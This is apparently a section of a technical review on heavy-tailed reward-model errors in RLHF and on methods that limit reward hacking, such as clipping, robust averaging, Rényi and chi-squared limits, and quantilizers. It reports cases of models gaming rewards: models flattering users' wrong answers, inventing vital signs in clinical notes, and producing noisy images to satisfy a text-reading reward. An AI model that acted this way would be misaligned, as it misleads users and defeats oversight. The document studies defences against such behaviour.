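Researchers who study rare harmful outputs face a similar problem, because they must use a test of a thousand queries to predict what will happen across millions in use. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate the probability p, however small, that each query produces a given behaviour. They convert p to a score, −ln(−ln p), and assume that the logarithm of the score's tail function is a straight line at high scores. They fit the line to the ten highest scores and extend it to estimate p for the riskiest query in a larger set.

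Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, and 86% of their forecasts for dangerous chemical and biological information were within a factor of ten of the true figure. Over a wider range of test sizes, 72% were. Their method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for fitting a normal distribution to all the scores. They caution that basing a forecast on ten scores makes it sensitive to which queries happen to be in the test.

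Statistical methods of this kind commonly rely on a few extreme observations. The estimators in *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) use only a small part of the sample. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses extreme value theory to estimate the chance that at least one of n future queries will exceed a chosen level of risk.

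*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) identifies two assumptions behind the straight-line method. First, the logarithm of the tail function must stay nearly linear as far out as the forecast extends. This assumption fails for normal, lognormal, Pareto and bounded scores. Second, the test must include the kinds of task that will produce the highest scores in use. In one of the paper's examples with natural prompts, the highest scores in use lay above the fitted line.

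A developer could try to forecast reward errors in the same way, by checking a sample of outputs and extending the tail of the errors. The second assumption would be hard to meet. In the one-in-a-thousand example, a sample of 900 outputs has a 41% chance of containing no errors. If it contained none, the fitted line would describe only the true values.

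## Ways to limit the damage

A developer can stop one extreme error from dominating by capping the reward, combining several scores so that no single one decides the result, or limiting how much training can raise the probability of any output. They can also look for errors and correct the scorer before training begins.

### Capping the reward

Kwa and colleagues write that a bounded or light-tailed reward function can prevent catastrophic Goodhart. The simplest way to bound a reward is to clip it, replacing every score above a cap with the cap. The cap has to apply to each output's score, because bounding only the average reward can leave true value near its starting point.

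If all scores lie in a range of width R, Pinsker's inequality gives

E_π[U] − E₀[U] ≤ R · √(KL(π‖π₀)/2).

With scores between −4 and 4, a policy with a KL of 0.0004 nats can gain at most 0.11 points. Without clipping, the same KL allowed a gain of 15 points with the scorer that makes one large error in a thousand outputs. The limit grows with the width of the range, so if scores can differ by a million points, the inequality still allows a gain of 14,000.

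Clipping changes best-of-n by creating ties. In a very large batch, many outputs reach the cap, and if the developer breaks ties at random, the winner is a random draw from the outputs that would have scored at least that much without clipping. In the one-in-a-thousand example, the winner's true value averages 3.2 with a cap of 3, 2.8 with a cap of 4, and 0.9 with a cap of 5. The right cap is near the score where errors start to outnumber good outputs, but that score is hard to find from a small sample.

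A cap also works better with a strong KL penalty than with a weak one. With a cap of 5 and β = 1, the best policy raises the average true value by about 1, and fewer than 1% of its outputs contain an error. With the same cap and β = 0.2, about 85% of the best policy's outputs contain an error.

Instead of clipping, a developer can compress high scores, such as by replacing every score U above 1 with 1 + ln U. This keeps the scores in the same order and creates no ties, so best-of-n still picks the same output. But it helps training under a KL penalty, because the logarithm turns a power-law tail into an exponential one. At β = 1, the best policy multiplies the probability of an output that originally scored 1,000 by about 2,700 before normalization, instead of by e¹⁰⁰⁰.

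All these changes do harm if the large rewards were real. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent. Financial returns are heavy-tailed, and clipping rewards removes the agent's incentive to take huge gains or losses into account. Suppose one strategy earns 0.5 every day, while another earns 2 on 99 days out of 100 and loses 1,000 on the other. The risky strategy loses about 8 a day on average. After clipping to the range from −1 to 1, it appears to earn 0.98 a day, almost twice as much as the safe one. Clipping can be harmless when the raw reward wasn't the real goal. Researchers who train agents on Atari games routinely clip changes in the game score to the same range.

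### Pass-or-fail checks

A test suite that gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure cannot produce extreme rewards. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cites a large training run that improved reasoning with rule-based rewards and no KL penalty.

The remaining problem is that a wrong program that passes gets the same reward as a correct one. Suppose 10% of a model's programs are correct and pass, and another 1% are wrong but pass. Best-of-n picks at random among the passing programs, so 91% of the programs it picks are correct, however large the batch. If, on a harder task, only 0.01% of programs are correct and 0.1% are wrong but pass, 9% of the programs it picks are correct.

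The best policy under a KL penalty has the same proportions of correct programs and false passes, because it multiplies the probability of every passing program by the same factor. An actual training run may do worse. Correct programs and false passes get the same reward, so training could settle on whichever kind is easier to produce.

An automatic check may also cover only part of what the designer wants. *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes image generators trained on a reward for rendering text that software can read. The models learned to earn this reward by producing noisy, unrealistic images with blurry backgrounds.

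### Averages that resist outliers

Some rewards average scores from several raters, reward models or steps. If the errors in these scores are independent and heavy-tailed, a large error in the average probably comes from just one of them.

If five reward models score the same output, each with the one-in-a-thousand error, their average is wrong by more than x if one of them is wrong by more than 5x. For large x, the probability of this is about x⁻³/25,000. Large errors are therefore 25 times rarer than with a single model, but the tail index is still 3. The median score is wrong by more than x only if at least three models are, which has a probability of about x⁻⁹/100,000,000. An error above 10 occurs once in 25 million outputs with the average and once in 10¹⁷ with the median.

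Wierman describes two other ways to estimate a mean from heavy-tailed data. His rule for designing such methods is to "minimize the impact of catastrophes".

In *trimming*, the analyst splits the data into two halves and uses one half to choose a low and a high cut-off. In the other half, the analyst raises any value below the low cut-off to that cut-off, lowers any value above the high cut-off to that one, and then averages the values.

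*Median-of-means* divides the data into equal groups, averages each group and takes the median of the averages. Suppose nine scores are split into (5, 6, 7), (6, 5, 7) and (6, 6, 300). The group averages are 6, 6 and 104, so the estimate is 6, while the ordinary average is 38.7. An outlier can distort only one group's average, so the estimate stays reasonable as long as fewer than half the group averages are distorted.

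Wierman compares the methods by the error that each exceeds with probability at most δ. For n values with standard deviation σ, the ordinary average has an error of about σ√(ln(1/δ)/n) if the tails are light, but the guarantee weakens to σ√(1/(nδ)) if they are heavy. For both robust methods, the slides give 9σ√(ln(8/δ)/n). With n = 10,000, the guarantees are as follows, in units of σ:

| Chance of a larger error, δ | Average, light tails | Average, heavy tails | Trimming or median-of-means |
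|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.23 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.03 | 1 | 0.30 |
| 1 in a million | 0.04 | 10 | 0.36 |

Because of the factor of 9, the robust guarantee is better than the one for the ordinary average only when δ is below about 1 in 700, but its advantage grows quickly as δ shrinks further. The analyst also has to choose δ in advance, since it determines the cut-offs or the number of groups, and Wierman notes that no method can avoid this. Trimming also tolerates some corrupted data, and median-of-means works even when the variance is infinite, though the formula for its error then can't include σ.

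These guarantees need many scores, since with five reward models and δ = 1 in 1,000, the robust formula allows an error as large as 12σ. The scores must also be independent. If one in a thousand of the errors in the example above affected all five models equally, the median would be wrong by more than 10 about once in a billion outputs, 100 million times as often as with independent errors.

A robust average also discards extreme scores that are correct. If four reviewers like a program and the fifth finds that it deletes the user's files, taking the median discards the fifth reviewer's score. Trimming the scores for the steps of a long task makes sense when each step is a noisy sample of the agent's usual performance. But if the total over all the steps is what matters, trimming may remove the score for the one step that ruined the task.

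### Pessimistic rewards

When reward models disagree, a developer can deliberately lean towards the lower scores. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* compared three ways of combining a group of models: taking the mean, taking the minimum, and subtracting a multiple of the variance from the mean. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three from one formula,

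−β · ln E[exp(−r/β)],

where r is the score of a randomly chosen model in the group. The formula gives the worst average score that an adversary could produce by changing the weights of the models, if the adversary pays β for each nat of KL. When β is very large the result is the mean, and when β is close to zero it is the minimum. If the scores follow a normal distribution, it is exactly the mean minus the variance divided by 2β.

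Real scores may be far from normal, and then the rules can disagree wildly. The table uses ten models and β = 1.

| Scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus half the variance | Full formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight give 10, two give 0 | 8 | 0 | −0.9 | 1.6 |
| Nine give 0, one gives 1,000 | 100 | 0 | −49,900 | 0.1 |

In the second row, one model has badly overrated the output. This raises the mean by a tenth of the error. The variance rule overcorrects because the variance grows with the square of the outlier, and the resulting score is far below any that a model gave. The outlier barely changes the result of the full formula.

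An extremely *low* score from one mistaken model can cause a good output to be rejected. If nine models give 10 and one gives −1,000, the full formula gives about −998. For heavy-tailed scores, Hahami and colleagues suggest a rule based on quantiles, such as the average of the lowest scores. They also warn that five models are too few to estimate the variance well, because the estimate is typically off by about 71%, and that models in a group can share faults.

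The reward model can learn to be pessimistic. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), policies trained on an ordinary reward model performed much better with a KL penalty than without one, while those trained on a pessimistic reward model did better without it.

A method by He and colleagues uses disagreement between reward models to decide which images need a KL penalty. For each image, it takes the share of the batch that the image beats on the proxy reward and subtracts the average share that it beats on two other reward models. An image that beats 95% of the batch on the proxy but only 35% on the others gets 0.60, which marks it as suspicious. They found that penalising only about the most suspicious 10% was enough to prevent reward hacking. The comparison uses ranks, so the size of an extreme score doesn't distort it, but the other two models must not share the proxy's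 fault.

### Tighter limits on the policy

A KL limit fails for heavy-tailed errors because it charges only the logarithm of how much likelier an output becomes. A stricter limit charges more for the same change. Write w(y) = π(y)/π₀(y) for this ratio. The Rényi divergence of order a, for a > 1, is

D_a(π‖π₀) = ln E₀[wᵃ] / (a − 1).

The Rényi divergence of order a approaches the KL divergence as a approaches 1. At order 2 it equals ln(1 + χ²), where χ² = E₀[(w − 1)²] is the chi-squared divergence. As a goes to infinity, it approaches the logarithm of the largest ratio w. For any two policies, the Rényi divergence never falls as the order rises, so limiting it at any order above 1 also limits the KL divergence.

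The average error under the new policy is E₀[wX]. Hölder's inequality separates the change in the policy from the size of the errors:

E_π[|X|] ≤ E₀[wᵃ]^(1/a) · E₀[|X|^(a/(a−1))]^((a−1)/a).

Limiting the trained policy's Rényi divergence of order a > 1 from the base policy puts an upper limit on the trained policy's average error, if the base policy's errors have a finite moment of order a/(a − 1).

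| Limit on the policy | Moment of the error that must be finite | Power-law errors it can handle |
|---|---|---|
| KL | Average of exp(s·\|X\|) for some s > 0 | None |
| Rényi, order 1.5 | Third moment | α > 3 |
| Chi-squared, or Rényi of order 2 | Second moment (variance) | α > 2 |
| Rényi, order 3 | Moment of order 1.5 | α > 1.5 |
| Cap on the ratio w | Mean | α > 1 |

For a lognormal error, or a Weibull error with k < 1, every moment is finite, so any order above 1 is enough.

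The moment condition can't be weakened much. The construction that defeats a KL limit raises the frequency of errors above t to c/t. If the tail is t^(−α), these rare errors contribute to E₀[wᵃ] in proportion to t^(α(a−1)−a). With α = 3 and order a = 1.2, the contribution scales as t^(−0.6), which vanishes as t grows, so the policy can still have a large average error with almost no divergence. With a = 2, the contribution grows in proportion to t, and the policy eventually exceeds the limit.

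#### Quantilizers and a chi-squared limit

A quantilizer picks at random from the top fraction q of the base policy's outputs, ranked by score. It has the highest average score of any policy that makes no output more than 1/q times as likely as it is under the base policy. A developer can approximate a quantilizer by drawing a large batch of outputs, ranking them by score and choosing at random from, say, the top 1%. A larger batch makes the approximation more accurate but, unlike in best-of-n, doesn't make the selection stronger.

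The average size of the error under a quantilizer is at most 1/q times its average size under the base policy. In the one-in-a-thousand example, the base policy's average error is 0.0015, so with q = 0.01 the average error can't exceed 0.15. It is in fact about 0.05. The true value averages 2.6, whereas best-of-n with a million draws gave a true value of only 0.4.

For a chi-squared limit, subtracting the averages first gives a tighter bound than the general formula:

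E_π[X] ≤ E₀[X] + √χ² · σ_X.

The standard deviation of the error, σ_X, is 0.055, so a chi-squared limit of 1 keeps the average error below 0.06. The best policy within this limit has an average error of about 0.005 and an average true value of 0.94.

A chi-squared limit is looser than the quantilizer's limit. The quantilizer with q = 0.01 has a chi-squared divergence of 99, but a chi-squared limit of 99 also allows policies that make a few rare outputs more than 100 times likelier. It therefore guarantees only that the average error is below 0.55.

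In a language model, the cap has to apply to whole answers. If each token could become at most 1.2 times more likely, a 100-token answer could still become about 80 million times more likely. Some training algorithms clip token ratios, but they compare the policy with a recent version of itself, so the changes can accumulate over many updates.

### Training with a Rényi penalty

Zhang and colleagues work out what the best policy looks like under a Rényi limit. For a limit of order a that isn't loose enough to allow only the top-scoring outputs, it is

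π*(y) ∝ π₀(y) · (U(y) − t)₊^(1/(a−1)).

The plus sign means that outputs scoring below t get zero probability. The threshold t is set so that the policy exactly reaches the limit. This form comes from giving each output the ratio w that maximises (U − t)w − λwᵃ for some multiplier λ. When U is above t, setting the derivative to zero gives U − t = aλ·w^(a−1).

Under a KL penalty with β = 1, tilting favours an output that scores 1,000 above t over one that scores 1 above it by a factor of e⁹⁹⁹. With a penalty of order 2 the factor is 1,000, and with order 3 it is about 32. As the order grows, the factor approaches 1, which gives the quantilizer.

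Their main guarantee assumes that the tail of the reward is no heavier than exp(−(x/C)^θ), apart from a constant factor. The scale C and the shape θ play the parts of b and k in the Weibull distribution. For any policy, the gain in average reward is then at most

C · (2^(1/θ) · [D_a + c]^(1/θ) + 2),

where the constant c depends only on a and θ. This rules out unlimited reward at a fixed divergence, which a KL limit can't do when θ < 1. However, the assumption excludes Pareto and lognormal rewards, although the argument from Hölder's inequality covers many of them. The bound is also very loose. With θ = ½ and order 2, the paper's constants allow a gain of 335C even when the policy hasn't changed at all. Zhang and colleagues list sharper constants as a task for future work.

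#### Best-of-n

The same paper shows that best-of-n has a limited Rényi divergence. Raising the density of the winner's rank, n·uⁿ⁻¹, to the power a and integrating over u gives

D_a ≤ ln[nᵃ / (a(n − 1) + 1)] / (a − 1) ≤ ln n.

For n = 1,000, the bound is 6.2 nats at order 2, only slightly more than the 5.9 nats for KL. The two bounds are close because no output can become more than n times as likely as it was. By contrast, the policy that gained 15 points of reward at a KL of 0.0004 nats has a divergence of about 25 nats at order 2.

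Under the paper's assumption about the tail, the reward from best-of-n grows at most roughly as (ln n)^(1/θ), and Zhang and colleagues conclude that best-of-n avoids *severe* catastrophic Goodhart. Their conclusion applies to the proxy reward, and true value can still fall back toward its average. If the error's tail is exp(−√x) and the true value is standard normal, the largest error in a million draws is around 190 and the largest true value is around 5. The selected output will then almost certainly have a large error and an ordinary true value.

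#### Experiments with amplified rewards

In the experiments that raised the training reward to the 6th, 8th or 10th power, the stronger judge's score rose at first and then collapsed with a KL penalty. Zhang and colleagues repeated the runs with Rényi penalties of every whole-number order from 2 to 10, keeping β at 1, and the judge's score typically rose and then levelled off. They trained for up to 1,500 steps on 50,000 prompts and tested the model every 10 steps on 128 other prompts.

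They also replaced the power transformation with centred Weibull noise, with shape parameters from 0.2 to 0.5. At orders 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, the judge's score again rose and levelled off. The plots for this version don't include any KL runs, so they are weaker evidence that the choice of penalty made the difference.

To check that the 8th power had made the tails heavier, they compared the average of exp(sU) before and after the change. At s = −0.4, it rose from 1.8 to about 5.8 million in the KL run, and by a factor of 8 × 10¹³ in the run at order 2. This average mainly reflects low rewards when s is negative, so the evidence for a heavier upper tail comes from the histograms and quantile plots.

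#### Experiments with meaningless text

Zhang and colleagues also compared a KL penalty with Rényi penalties of orders 2 and 4, again at β = 1, in the experiment with meaningless token sequences. In that experiment, a 1.7-billion-parameter model attacked an 8-billion-parameter reward model, and training used 5,000 prompts with eight answers to each.

At orders 2 and 4, the separate reward model's score tended to rise with the target reward and then level off, whereas under KL it had risen and then fallen. The upper tail of the target reward was also closer to that of a normal distribution, especially at order 4. This plateau doesn't show that the text had become useful, since the separate model scored the answers without seeing the prompts and may have faults of its own.

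#### A penalty is weaker than a limit

The theorem applies to a fixed limit on the Rényi divergence, but the experiments used a penalty, β · D_a, subtracted from the reward. For a heavy-tailed reward, this penalised objective still has no maximum.

Restricting a policy to outputs that score above t makes each of them 1/F̄(t) times as likely. The Rényi divergence is therefore ln(1/F̄(t)) at every order, the same as the KL divergence. In the one-in-a-thousand example with t = 1,000, a Rényi penalty with β = 1 subtracts about 28 points from an average reward of 1,500, as the KL penalty does.

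The penalty may still help during training by making the first steps towards rare errors reduce the reward net of the penalty. Suppose a policy raises the frequency of scores above 1,000 to 1 in 100,000. The reward rises by 0.015 points and the KL penalty is only 0.0002, so the net reward increases immediately. At order 2 the penalty is 4.6, and it remains larger than the gain until these outputs exceed 1% of the total. Training by small steps could therefore stay near the base policy even though a much higher reward exists elsewhere.

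The comparison also changes the penalty's strength along with its shape. A Rényi divergence of order above 1 is at least as large as the KL divergence for the same policy, so β = 1 is stricter at higher orders. A stronger KL penalty might also have prevented some of the collapse.

Estimating a Rényi divergence from samples is also difficult. The policy with a KL of 0.0004 nats changes its behaviour in only one output in 100,000, but these outputs account for nearly all of its order-2 Rényi divergence of 25 nats. A sample of 1,000 outputs would probably contain none of them, so the estimate would be close to zero. Zhang and colleagues estimated the divergence during evaluation on 16 prompts to save computation.

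### Chi-squared penalties in practice

A penalty on the chi-squared divergence itself, without the logarithm, doesn't have the same weakness. In the example above, producing only scores over 1,000 gives a chi-squared divergence of about 10¹², far more than the reward can offset. If the reward has standard deviation σ, the largest possible gain after subtracting β · χ² is σ²/(4β).

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on people's comparisons without a separate reward model. It replaces ln w in the DPO formula with w + ln w, which is equivalent to penalising chi-squared and KL together. If rewards lie between 0 and R, the best policy then multiplies any output's probability by at most 1 + R/β, up to a constant factor. With KL alone, the limit is about exp(R/β). For R =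 10 and β = 1, the limits are 11 with both penalties and about 22,000 with KL alone.

One argument for chi-squared divergence is that it measures how well a reward model's accuracy carries over to a new policy. A reward model learns from the base policy's outputs, so its average squared error is small on those outputs. Hölder's inequality at order 2 then limits its average error under the new policy.

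Huang and colleagues prove that, given enough data, their method does nearly as well as any policy whose typical outputs the training data covers well. They assume rewards are bounded by a value R, so the theorem doesn't address unbounded errors. The guarantee also contains a factor of e^(2R), which is about 485 million for R = 10. They describe this factor as intrinsic to the Bradley–Terry model.

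*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) proposes a method that applies a chi-squared penalty when choosing among outputs and needs no further training. In best-of-n, selection gets stronger as the batch grows. The proposed method instead sets the strength of selection with a separate parameter, β. A larger batch then brings the choice closer to a fixed target policy, and performance doesn't fall as the batch grows.

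Most RLHF implementations nevertheless still use KL regularisation as of 2026, according to Lambert, who adds that many other forms of regularisation appeared in the literature and then disappeared in the next model from the same line of research.

### Finding rare errors before training

A developer can use a small number of expert labels to correct the scorer, rather than restraining the policy. Labelling ordinary outputs is unlikely to reveal a rare error. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) examines which outputs to label instead.

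They assume that the developer labels some outputs, adjusts the scorer to fit them, and then trains under a KL penalty with weight β. The trained policy's shortfall, compared with training on the true value directly, is at most

(1/(2β)) · coverage · variance.

The variance here is the variance of the scorer's remaining errors on the labelling distribution. Coverage is the largest ratio, across all outputs and all policies that training might produce, of an output's probability under the policy to its probability under the labelling distribution. Coverage is large if an output is rare among the labelled examples but could become common after training.

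To make this factor as small as possible, they consider every reward function close to the current scorer, and the policy that training on each one would produce. For each output, they take the highest probability that any of these policies gives it. These probabilities, rescaled to add up to 1, form the *envelope* distribution. A developer can sample from it by optimising against the current scorer, drawing outputs from the resulting policy and accepting the less likely ones more often.

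In a simple model, a scorer overrates K different bad outputs, which together make up a small fraction ε of what the base policy produces. Finding nearly all of them requires labeling on the order of K·ln K outputs sampled from the envelope, or about 1/ε times as many sampled from the base policy.

Dandapanthula and colleagues tested this on trivia questions where the user states a wrong belief and the judge rewards agreement. The model could give only the correct answer or the user's. It was wrong 3.1% of the time before optimisation and 37.7% afterwards. After 256 labels on ordinary outputs, the optimised model's error rate was still above 33%, but 256 labels on outputs drawn from the envelope reduced it to 2.1%. Labelling all 116 possible answers took about 450 draws from the envelope and more than 14,000 from the base policy.

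In a second test, a model wrote clinical notes from doctor-patient conversations, and a judge rewarded completeness. This encouraged the model to invent vital signs, such as a blood pressure that nobody had mentioned. Another model rewrote the judge's instructions after seeing eight labelled notes.

| Model | Notes with three or more invented vital signs | Quality (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.6% | 0.651 |
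| After training, labels on ordinary notes | 19.8% | 0.563 |
| After training, labels on envelope notes | 1.0% | 0.658 |

Most of the benefit came from preventing a decline, since quality rose by only 0.007 over the untrained model. The quality scores came from a language model instead of a physician.

Both tests concern errors that are rare but limited in size. The method assumes that the true reward differs from the scorer's by no more than a chosen amount, so it could miss a heavy-tailed error larger than the developer allowed for. Setting that amount high can make rejection sampling very slow.

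### Small average errors and true value

If the error is limited, the true value is certain to improve only when the score rises by more than the error can.

A quantilizer can fail this test badly. In the earlier example, the true value is +1 or −1 and only the bad outputs have errors, which are normally distributed. Good outputs always score 1, and 1.1% of all outputs are bad ones that score more. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 therefore picks only bad outputs, so the average true value of its outputs is −1. Its guarantee still holds, but it only ensures that the average size of the error is below 40, while true values differ by at most 2. With q = 0.1, most of the selected outputs are good and the average true value is 0.77.

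A strict limit also restricts real improvement. With a chi-squared limit of 1, the average true value can't rise by more than one standard deviation, even if the scorer is perfect.

A bounded score also doesn't limit the harm an output can do. A program that passes every test earns 1 even if it destroys a company's records. A ratio cap does limit how much training can increase the rate of such events, but the limit is a multiple of the base policy's rate. If the base policy causes a disaster once in ten million outputs, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 could cause one in every 100,000.

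*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* calls the KL penalty "a last-resort hedge" that limits the damage a faulty proxy can do without repairing the proxy. The stricter limits don't repair it either. They keep the policy closer to outputs the base policy already produces, so their safety depends on how good those outputs are and whether the scorer ranks them correctly.
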